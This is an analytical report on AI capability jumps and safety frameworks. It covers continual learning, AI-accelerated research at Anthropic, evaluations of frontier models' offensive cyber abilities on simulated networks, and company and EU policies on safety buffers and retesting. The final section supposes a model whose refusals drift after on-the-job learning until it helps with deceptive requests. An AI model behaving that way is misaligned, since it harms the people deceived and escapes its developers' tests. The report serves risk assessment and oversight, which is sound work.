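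No deployed frontier model is known to learn this way, though a laboratory could be privately testing one that does. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. With less than a month left, his prediction can come true only if notes and long context count as a solution.

The first uses of weight updates probably won't involve a separate model for every user. For instance, a developer could update one shared model with recent news overnight, or a large company could pay for a version that keeps learning from its code and documents. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the company's version could be worth the cost if it had a better knowledge of the company than an experienced employee.

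### The physical world

Other candidates have less evidence behind them. One is an internal model of how objects move and interact, which Yann LeCun has long said language models lack. In late 2025, the best models scored near chance at spotting physically impossible videos, which confirms the weakness. LeCun expects that fixing it will take a fundamental advance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if routine engineering were enough, since general models tend to improve on many tests at once.

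In measurements available by early 2026, the tasks that models could complete when operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could complete in software or mathematics, partly because of poor perception. Robots also encounter a far greater variety of situations than programs that work only with text.

But only some jobs seem to need this component. Although no one had solved intuitive physics, AI proved famous theorems and wrote most of the leading laboratories' code in 2026.

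### Learning from few examples

Models need far more text than people do. Somebody who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by age 20. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as much text. This comparison overstates the model's inefficiency somewhat, because people also learn from sight, touch and experiment, and the model stores far more knowledge than any person does.

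The gap is large in pretraining but much smaller when a deployed model learns from its context. A few examples are often enough to teach it a new notation or writing style. Astra likewise learned ARC-AGI-3's games as it played, usually in fewer moves than a person, but it kept what it learned only in its context and notes.

Learning from few examples is therefore probably not a separate missing component. Models can already do it in context, but they don't retain what they learn. A way to move that learning into the weights without damaging the model might solve much of the problem. Models that need less pretraining data would still be useful for subjects with little data of any kind, such as rare diseases.

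### Choosing good questions

AI systems solve problems people set for them, but it is less clear that they can choose problems worth solving. Toby Ord, quoted by Patel, writes that there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Counting solved conjectures may understate how much this matters, because mathematicians value a conjecture largely for the ideas people develop while working on it.

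Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. He also thinks machine learning needs it less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand something, while AI labs mostly want a recipe that trains better models and don't much care why it works. Trying a vast number of known ideas in new combinations would be a productive way to improve AI, even if it would be a dull way to do mathematics.

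That is right about small experiments, but a full training run costs so much that a laboratory can afford only a few, and some of the best ideas show their value only at scale. Someone has to decide which of a thousand small-scale results to test in a full run. A system with poor judgement would waste those runs, however fast it worked. AI will probably speed up research a great deal before it has good judgement, but it may not fully automate research until then.

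### A bottleneck that lost weight

Patel's forecasts show that the importance of a missing component can change while it is still missing. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect anyone to solve it within the next few years. He gave this as his first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories did. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another company, agreed with him on Patel's podcast some months later.

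Others doubted from the start that continual learning mattered so much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it might turn out to be easier than it looked. The researcher Nathan Lambert called it a distraction that appeals to algorithm designers, and expected larger systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz thought language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually and improved little in other ways.

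Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

He first cites the surge in mathematics and reports from inside the laboratories as evidence. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of this required a model that learns after deployment.

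Continual learning seems to matter less for AI research than for many other jobs. Experiments are often short, and their results are in files that a fresh copy of the model can read in seconds. The same model would be at a greater disadvantage in an office where much of the knowledge is in people's heads. If AI systems do become that good at research, they could also work on continual learning, so its absence need not delay Patel's later dates by much.

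His new forecast still depends on the step from mathematics to AI research, where final results are slower and more expensive to check. He changed his mind within three months, which is a reason to be cautious about both forecasts.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about that step comes from METR, the evaluation group that also measures time horizons. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

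METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure behind this estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

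The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

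METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old rate, it would have been about 1.08 times the old rate without AI, and AI's contribution would be much smaller.

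Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR takes no payment for such work but depends on companies for access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

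Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its successors), notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The unreleased models rule out the reading that there was one step up, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, though he says someone who looked only at public models could argue for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

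METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year. But it understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" there.

If research has sped up, the remaining components may arrive sooner. Alexander estimated a typical wait of nine years for another advance as big as the transformer, which would shrink to four and a half at twice the old pace. But METR measured only progress on benchmarks, and the discovery of new components may not have sped up as much. Laboratories can raise benchmark scores by applying known methods to more tasks, which is the kind of work AI already does well.

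Researchers can now score continual learning, so AI agents could try thousands of variations on Titans or Hope in small models, but checking whether a method keeps working over months of use takes longer. Asawa and colleagues kept their own sequences short partly because longer ones would cost more, take longer to run and be harder to validate. Agents can simulate months of work in days, but a simulated job may lack the details that a person would take months to learn.

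## Have dangerous capabilities jumped when something new arrived?

If AI research is speeding up, dangerous abilities could also arrive sooner than their past progress suggests. To show that a missing component caused a jump in a dangerous ability, researchers would need measurements of that ability over time, a result well above the trend, and a component whose arrival explains that result. Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best measurements, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The most closely studied case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to use for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

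### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, a way to take advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI's method. Most of the benchmarks test exploits. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of Mythos Preview, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

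There is less evidence of a jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and that much extra searching would probably have turned up more flaws with an older model too. The developers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, had already used several AI scanners on it when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

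According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. The model did less well on tasks that needed judgement. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

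### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures progress in autonomous cyber capability by 80% time horizons, as METR does for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of a human expert's work. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised its estimate of annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

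These tests can't show by how much. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task that the Institute sets to keep results comparable. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and also completed the sixth once the Institute lifted the limit. If the 4.7-month doubling time is right, Epoch AI's seven months would correspond to tasks about 2.8 times as long.

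The Institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to capture, in 32 steps. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model had captured it before the Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. The Institute later tested the newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received.

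| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 at first, later 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 |

The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The difference between the two versions shows that a notable jump can happen without a new product. However, neither network had active defenders, and the models started with access to the network and weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

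### The case that it was on trend

*How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026, finds hardly any jump. On CyberGym, a benchmark of past software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Mythos Preview also matched the trend on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests defence. Across the available tests combined, Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. The 90th percentile estimate for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months. Although Opus 4.6 never completed the 32-step test The Last Ones, its best attempt got through 28 steps.

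Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up the two versions. The blog analysis appeared before the Institute published results for the newer version, and Epoch AI agrees that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also had two newer, harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which account for much of the lead.

They still disagree about CyberGym. The blog analysis treats it as the strongest evidence against a large jump, while Epoch AI suspects that the best models are already close to the highest meaningful score, partly because some task descriptions are too vague. A test can't show a large lead when scores are already near its ceiling, so Epoch AI's figure is the better estimate for the version that partners received, at least for exploits.

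The choice of release date adds further uncertainty. Analysts usually date a model by its general release, but Mythos Preview never had one, so they used its announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. That difference is small compared with a lead of seven months, but nearly twice as long as a lead of 0.75 months.

### When steady progress looks sudden

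From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 16 to 22, while complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts. The change in complete attacks looks more sudden because a complete attack requires every step to succeed. If there are 32 independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of a complete attack is *p*<sup>32</sup>.

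| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A rise from 90% to 98% per step would take a model from rare success to success in more than half of its attempts.

We can check how well this simple model fits. If an attempt ends at the first failed step, the average number of steps completed is

*p*(1 − *p*<sup>32</sup>) / (1 − *p*)

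If every step were equally hard, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 would imply about 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have completed about two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview between four and five. Opus 4.6 completed none and Mythos Preview completed three. Ten attempts are too few to prove anything, and a model with Opus's calculated rate would complete none of ten about 9% of the time. But both results fall short, as they would if some of the later steps were harder than the rest.

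When the steps of a task differ in difficulty, the average success rate per step can hide a missing component. Suppose a task requires 32 steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first 31 but only 10% of the time on the last. It completes 7% of its attempts. If it acquires the skill it lacked and its success rate on the last step rises to 90%, it completes 66%. The average success rate per step rises only from 96% to 99%, so an observer who looked only at that average would see smooth progress and miss the component.

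Independence can also fail in the other direction. If a model starts half its attempts with a good plan and succeeds at 99% of steps, and starts the other half with a bad plan and succeeds at 85%, it completes about 37% of all attempts. A model that succeeded at 92% of steps in every attempt would have the same average success rate per step but complete only 7% of attempts. Agents can notice an error and try again, so their success rate per step depends on how long they are allowed to work. The Institute found that scores on The Last Ones were still rising at the test's limit of 100 million tokens.

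The Cooling Tower results hint that a single obstacle held back the first version of Mythos Preview. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network, so the test did not measure what it could do with the industrial part. The newer version got through. The Institute has not said whether one skill improved or all of them improved a little.

### What caused the jump?

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tracks general ability with its own version of the ECI, which includes many internal benchmarks. It fitted one line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to those from that date on. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. When the break is at Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, the second line runs through only two models, which is too few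 to tell whether ability jumped once or began rising faster.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an independent analysis, estimates from the same figures that Anthropic made six to 8.6 months of normal progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. That compares Anthropic only with its own past. *How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with the leading models of all companies and puts its general ability just one to two months ahead. Some of Anthropic's leap may therefore come from its choice of benchmarks, or from having been behind its rivals on some of them.

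Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and says that AI gave no significant help. It interviewed the people involved but withholds the details of the advance, which it calls "research-sensitive". It also did not know whether the faster pace would continue. This account is consistent with either a new component or a better way of doing something familiar.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining, improved it, or both, and that the model took about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train. That is roughly what a leading model would use in 2026 if it followed the long-run trend in training compute, so compute alone would not explain a jump above the industry's trend. It could explain a jump above Anthropic's own trend if the company's earlier models had been below the compute trend. Leaked information about a new class of Anthropic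 models, larger than Opus, fits this explanation.

Events after the announcement give some indirect evidence. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which landed on the company's old trend. If the jump had come from a post-training method that took little compute, Anthropic could have used it in Opus 4.7 too, so its absence there would need explaining. Nine days is a short time, though, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to hold the method back. An advantage from a larger pretrained model, by contrast, would not carry over to a smaller one. GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trend at almost the same time, which suggests that at least part of the cause was something several laboratories were doing. In June, Claude Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber tests, so Mythos Preview's lead looks more like a jump in level than the start of much faster improvement.

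These models could have learned to hack without being trained specifically for it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. This does not explain why a model one or two months ahead in general was seven months ahead in exploits. Tests that give no credit for an almost finished attack make small gains look larger, as in the 32-step example. Epoch AI's index should correct for most of this effect, though less reliably on new benchmarks with results from only a few models.

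More or better pretraining is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Only Anthropic could run the ablation that would settle the question, which is to train the same model without the advance the company mentions.

### Astra and a network meant to last

The next jump came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI Security Institute spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a harder network with no deliberately planted way in. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models captured the network in every completed attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

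The success rate rose from zero with Sol to 100% with Astra, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports more varied results for the same two models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed attempts | none succeeded | 11 of 11 succeeded |
| Challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
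| Finding and exploiting flaws, short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Evading defences, short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Hardest class of real-system challenges | none | none |

Astra improved a great deal at long attacks but barely at evasion. Zero Energy could not test for that weakness because it had automatic security controls but no people watching it. If the Institute had built a network that required evasion, it might have seen no jump.

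Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes further limits. The Institute switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Institute can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and a new network has no earlier trend for comparison, so nobody can say how many months ahead of trend the result is.

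The Institute did observe behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools instead of only applying known methods. This might reflect a new component in training, or steady improvement might have made the models good enough for their experiments to produce useful results. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the increase over Sol significant but does not say what produced it.

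### Weaknesses in cryptography

Even less is public about the most recent case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, though they had earlier expected the move to take several years.

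The companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes. Three days earlier, three American agencies had said in a statement that they found no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the National Security Agency alone had called the findings "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

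Without dates or a series of earlier results, outsiders can't tell whether the findings lie above a trend or identify what caused them. A general rise in mathematical ability would be enough to explain them, since a flaw that has always existed is like an open problem, and becomes findable as soon as some model is good enough. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which is some evidence against a component known to only one of them. A slightly older model might also have found the same weaknesses if somebody had asked it to search as hard.

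### Why biology looks different

The same model can jump in one dangerous field and not in another. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview as more capable than earlier models but "effectively similar" for the purposes of its risk assessment. The company judged the risk of catastrophe from these weapons to be very low but not negligible. For new kinds of weapon, it judged the risk to be low, with substantial uncertainty, and described the overall picture as similar to that in its previous report.

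This is weaker evidence of steady progress than it may seem, because risk categories are so broad that a model's ability could rise well above trend without moving it into the next one. Hacking tests can run automatically, and the Institute had enough of them to calculate a doubling time. Anthropic's biology evaluations also include expert reviews and trials of how much the model helps people, which are slower to repeat and harder to turn into a trend. Biology therefore lacks the long series of comparable results needed to tell whether capabilities jumped.

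Cyber and biological risks may also really differ. Software gives a model immediate feedback, and an exploit is itself software, so a model can produce one from start to finish. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and skilled laboratory work. If those are the main limits, better advice from a model would raise the risk only a little for now, but it would add to an overhang.

### How well did people predict these results?

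Forecasters expected hacking ability to improve, but several expected it to take longer. The Institute nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and the next two models beat the new estimate. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls on organisations to rethink their risks.

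Anthropic also overestimated how long its lead would last. When it announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 nearly matched the earlier version within weeks. The newer version kept its lead for longer, but not for six months. On Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, Mythos Preview scored 29%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described at the start of September, scored 59%. (Irregular may have changed the test between these measurements.)

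In its best attempt at The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 had finished 28 of 32 steps, and Anthropic released it two months before announcing Mythos Preview. That partial result gave better warning than the count of complete attacks, which was still zero and suggested a long wait. Observers who tracked steps could have expected one of the next few models to complete the attack, even without knowing what would be new about it.

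None of these forecasts named a component in advance, and outsiders still can't name one for Mythos Preview, Astra or the cryptography findings. Measuring step counts and doubling times doesn't require knowing the component, but it does require access to the models. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard about its abilities, and the models that led to the cryptography findings were still unreleased when the companies announced the findings.

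## What can safety work do before the next component arrives?

A safety test measures a model together with the prompts, tools and software it had on the day. People can later improve any of these without repeating the expensive pretraining. GPT-6 Astra's score on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, nearly doubled when better connecting software preserved its reasoning. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill, the lower score would have understated the risk once the better software existed.

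### What cheap improvements are worth

Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this kind in 2023 and expressed them as compute-equivalent gains. The table shows five of their estimates, with the one-time compute each improvement needs as a share of pretraining compute, and the compute it uses per answer as a multiple of the original amount.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
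|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold with memory and search | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| Extra training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

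"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reports that most of the improvements it surveyed raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Training GPT-4 used roughly $50 million worth of compute, so an improvement at 0.01% of that cost would take about $5,000. Many people who could not afford to pretrain a leading model could therefore make an existing one more dangerous, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover them.

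The individual figures are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does best. A very high gain can also mean that extra compute hardly improves scores on that test. The gains probably don't multiply when developers combine several methods, though Davidson and colleagues had too little data to check.

The survey predates reasoning training, but Epoch AI's figures on general ability allow a rough estimate of how much reasoning training added. OpenAI's o1 started about nine months ahead of the old trend. If compute was growing fourfold a year and better algorithms multiplied that by another 2.7, nine months of progress equals about a sixfold gain in effective compute. By June 2026 the lead over the old trend had grown to nearly three years, or roughly a thousandfold by the same estimate, though other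 improvements contributed to that. A safety margin chosen for the initial jump would have run out long before then.

### How large a buffer?

A safety buffer is the gap between the level of ability at which safeguards start and the level that would be dangerous. Its size can be measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

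Suppose a model without later improvements would become dangerous at an effective compute of *T*. If a new method that multiplies effective compute by *g* might appear at any time, a model trained with *C* could come to perform like one trained with *gC*. It stays below the danger level only if *C* is less than *T*/*g*, so a possible tenfold gain requires safeguards at *T*/10. If effective compute can also grow fourfold before the next test, the safeguards have to start at *T*/40.

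Such buffers are demanding for developers. Effective compute is growing about elevenfold a year, so developers must have the safeguards ready about a year earlier for a tenfold buffer, and about 19 months earlier for a fortyfold buffer.

Testers measure success rates, not effective compute, so they need to convert one into the other. In this invented example, a 50% success rate on a set of tasks is dangerous, and a tenfold increase in effective compute raises success from 10% to 50%. That multiplies the odds of success by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1.

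| Gain to allow for | Success rate at which safeguards should start |
|---|---|
| 4 | 21% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% |

Anthropic's 2023 policy worked similarly. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. Much larger buffers are hard to test for, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 attempts.

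This kind of buffer relies on ability rising smoothly, but a missing component can keep the success rate near zero until the component arrives. Testers can get around this by supplying the component themselves, but only if they have thought of it. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack with one very hard step at the end, the model completed only 7% of its attempts. If testers carry out that step for it, it completes 73%, which shows how often it would succeed if it mastered the step.

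Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a smaller buffer by watching how customers use a model and blocking risky improvements. This works only while the developer controls access. Once the weights are public or stolen, the buffer has to cover every improvement anyone makes afterwards.

### What the companies' frameworks require

The three leading Western developers all began with numerical rules for retesting, and all three have dropped them.

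| Company | Early rule for retesting | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements, with a sixfold buffer | A report on risks every three to six months, and extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | When a release or update significantly raises capability |
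| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | Regularly, and more often if the buffer looks too small |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's early rules date from 2023, and Google DeepMind's date from 2024. Only OpenAI's explicitly mentioned the arrival of a new component.

Anthropic dropped its buffer in October 2024, after finding that its tests in one field were not designed to establish one. Its page on the policy's history explains that its techniques could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The assumption of smooth improvement looks weaker now. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities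 with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

A bigger change followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies, explains that these commitments were meant to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

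GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfill. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's current policy covers some models that only its staff use. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days count from the determination, even if staff began using the model earlier. A scaffold that outsiders build around an older model wouldn't trigger this requirement, though the next regular report might cover its effect.

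The policy also uses forecasts, since one of its thresholds is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI to double the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November which states that Anthropic has met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Acting on an expected ability works much like a buffer, and doesn't require knowing which component will bring it.

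Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. OpenAI had found early signs that Astra might reach its Critical threshold for hacking, and there had been a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute required. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. The early signs gave the company at least two weeks to prepare before it was sure.

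At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put a check at the stage where reasoning training produced its gains. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk. For internal use, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes isolated environments during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model.

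Google DeepMind keeps the idea of a safety buffer but gives no number for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provision for testing more often, or lowering the alert level, "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The evaluation gives the framework only 25% for explaining how it allows for post-training improvements. It calls for details of which improvements the company used in its tests and how it forecast later ones. It adds that reasoning models gain more from such improvements, because users can often raise performance by using more compute on each answer.

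### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about later gains. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for a margin to cover capability improvements after an assessment and any capabilities the tests failed to bring out.

Signatories also estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They have to update their report to the EU's AI Office if more post-training, new tools or extra compute per answer materially change what a model can do. They normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The code therefore covers the main ways a test result can become outdated, but each company decides how large the margin should be.

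### If models keep learning after release

Continual learning would be difficult for all these frameworks to handle, because they depend on people using the same model the developer tested. If the model's weights changed during use, the developer could no longer rely on that. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that safety properties could then drift in ways that are hard to monitor or predict.

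Learning after deployment could change how a model classifies things. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with deception. After months of work in a sales department, the model might classify some of those requests as ordinary persuasion. It could then help with them while still refusing the requests it classifies as deception.

A model's ability could also drift as it learns on the job. If that learning were worth 20% more training compute each month, a tenfold buffer would last less than 13 months, even if nobody improved the model in any other way. Developers would need to schedule tests based on how much a model had learned as well as when they released it.

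How hard that would be depends on how the learning is organised. If a developer updates one shared model overnight, it can test each new version before users receive it and return to the previous day's version if something goes wrong. The tests would have to be fast and automatic, which is possible for hacking but much harder for biology.

Separate weights for every customer would be a far bigger problem, because testing one copy would reveal little about the others. If one copy in 1,000 had learned something dangerous, testers who examined 300 random copies would have a 74% chance of finding no dangerous ones. They would have to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Running quick automatic checks on every copy would probably work better than testing a few thoroughly.

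Other practices would need to change too:

- Developers would have to save earlier versions of the weights and a record of what each copy had learned from, or investigators could not reproduce an incident.
- They would need to limit which parts of a model could change. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests keeping new learning in a removable adapter, without being sure that it would work.
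- Safety reports would need a shorter delay. Anthropic's can describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, which does no harm if the weights are frozen but could make a report on a learning model out of date from the start.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the emphasis of safety work will shift from tests before release to monitoring during use and the analysis of incidents. That seems right for mistakes that people can undo, but monitoring can't replace testing if it detects an irreversible act only after it has happened.

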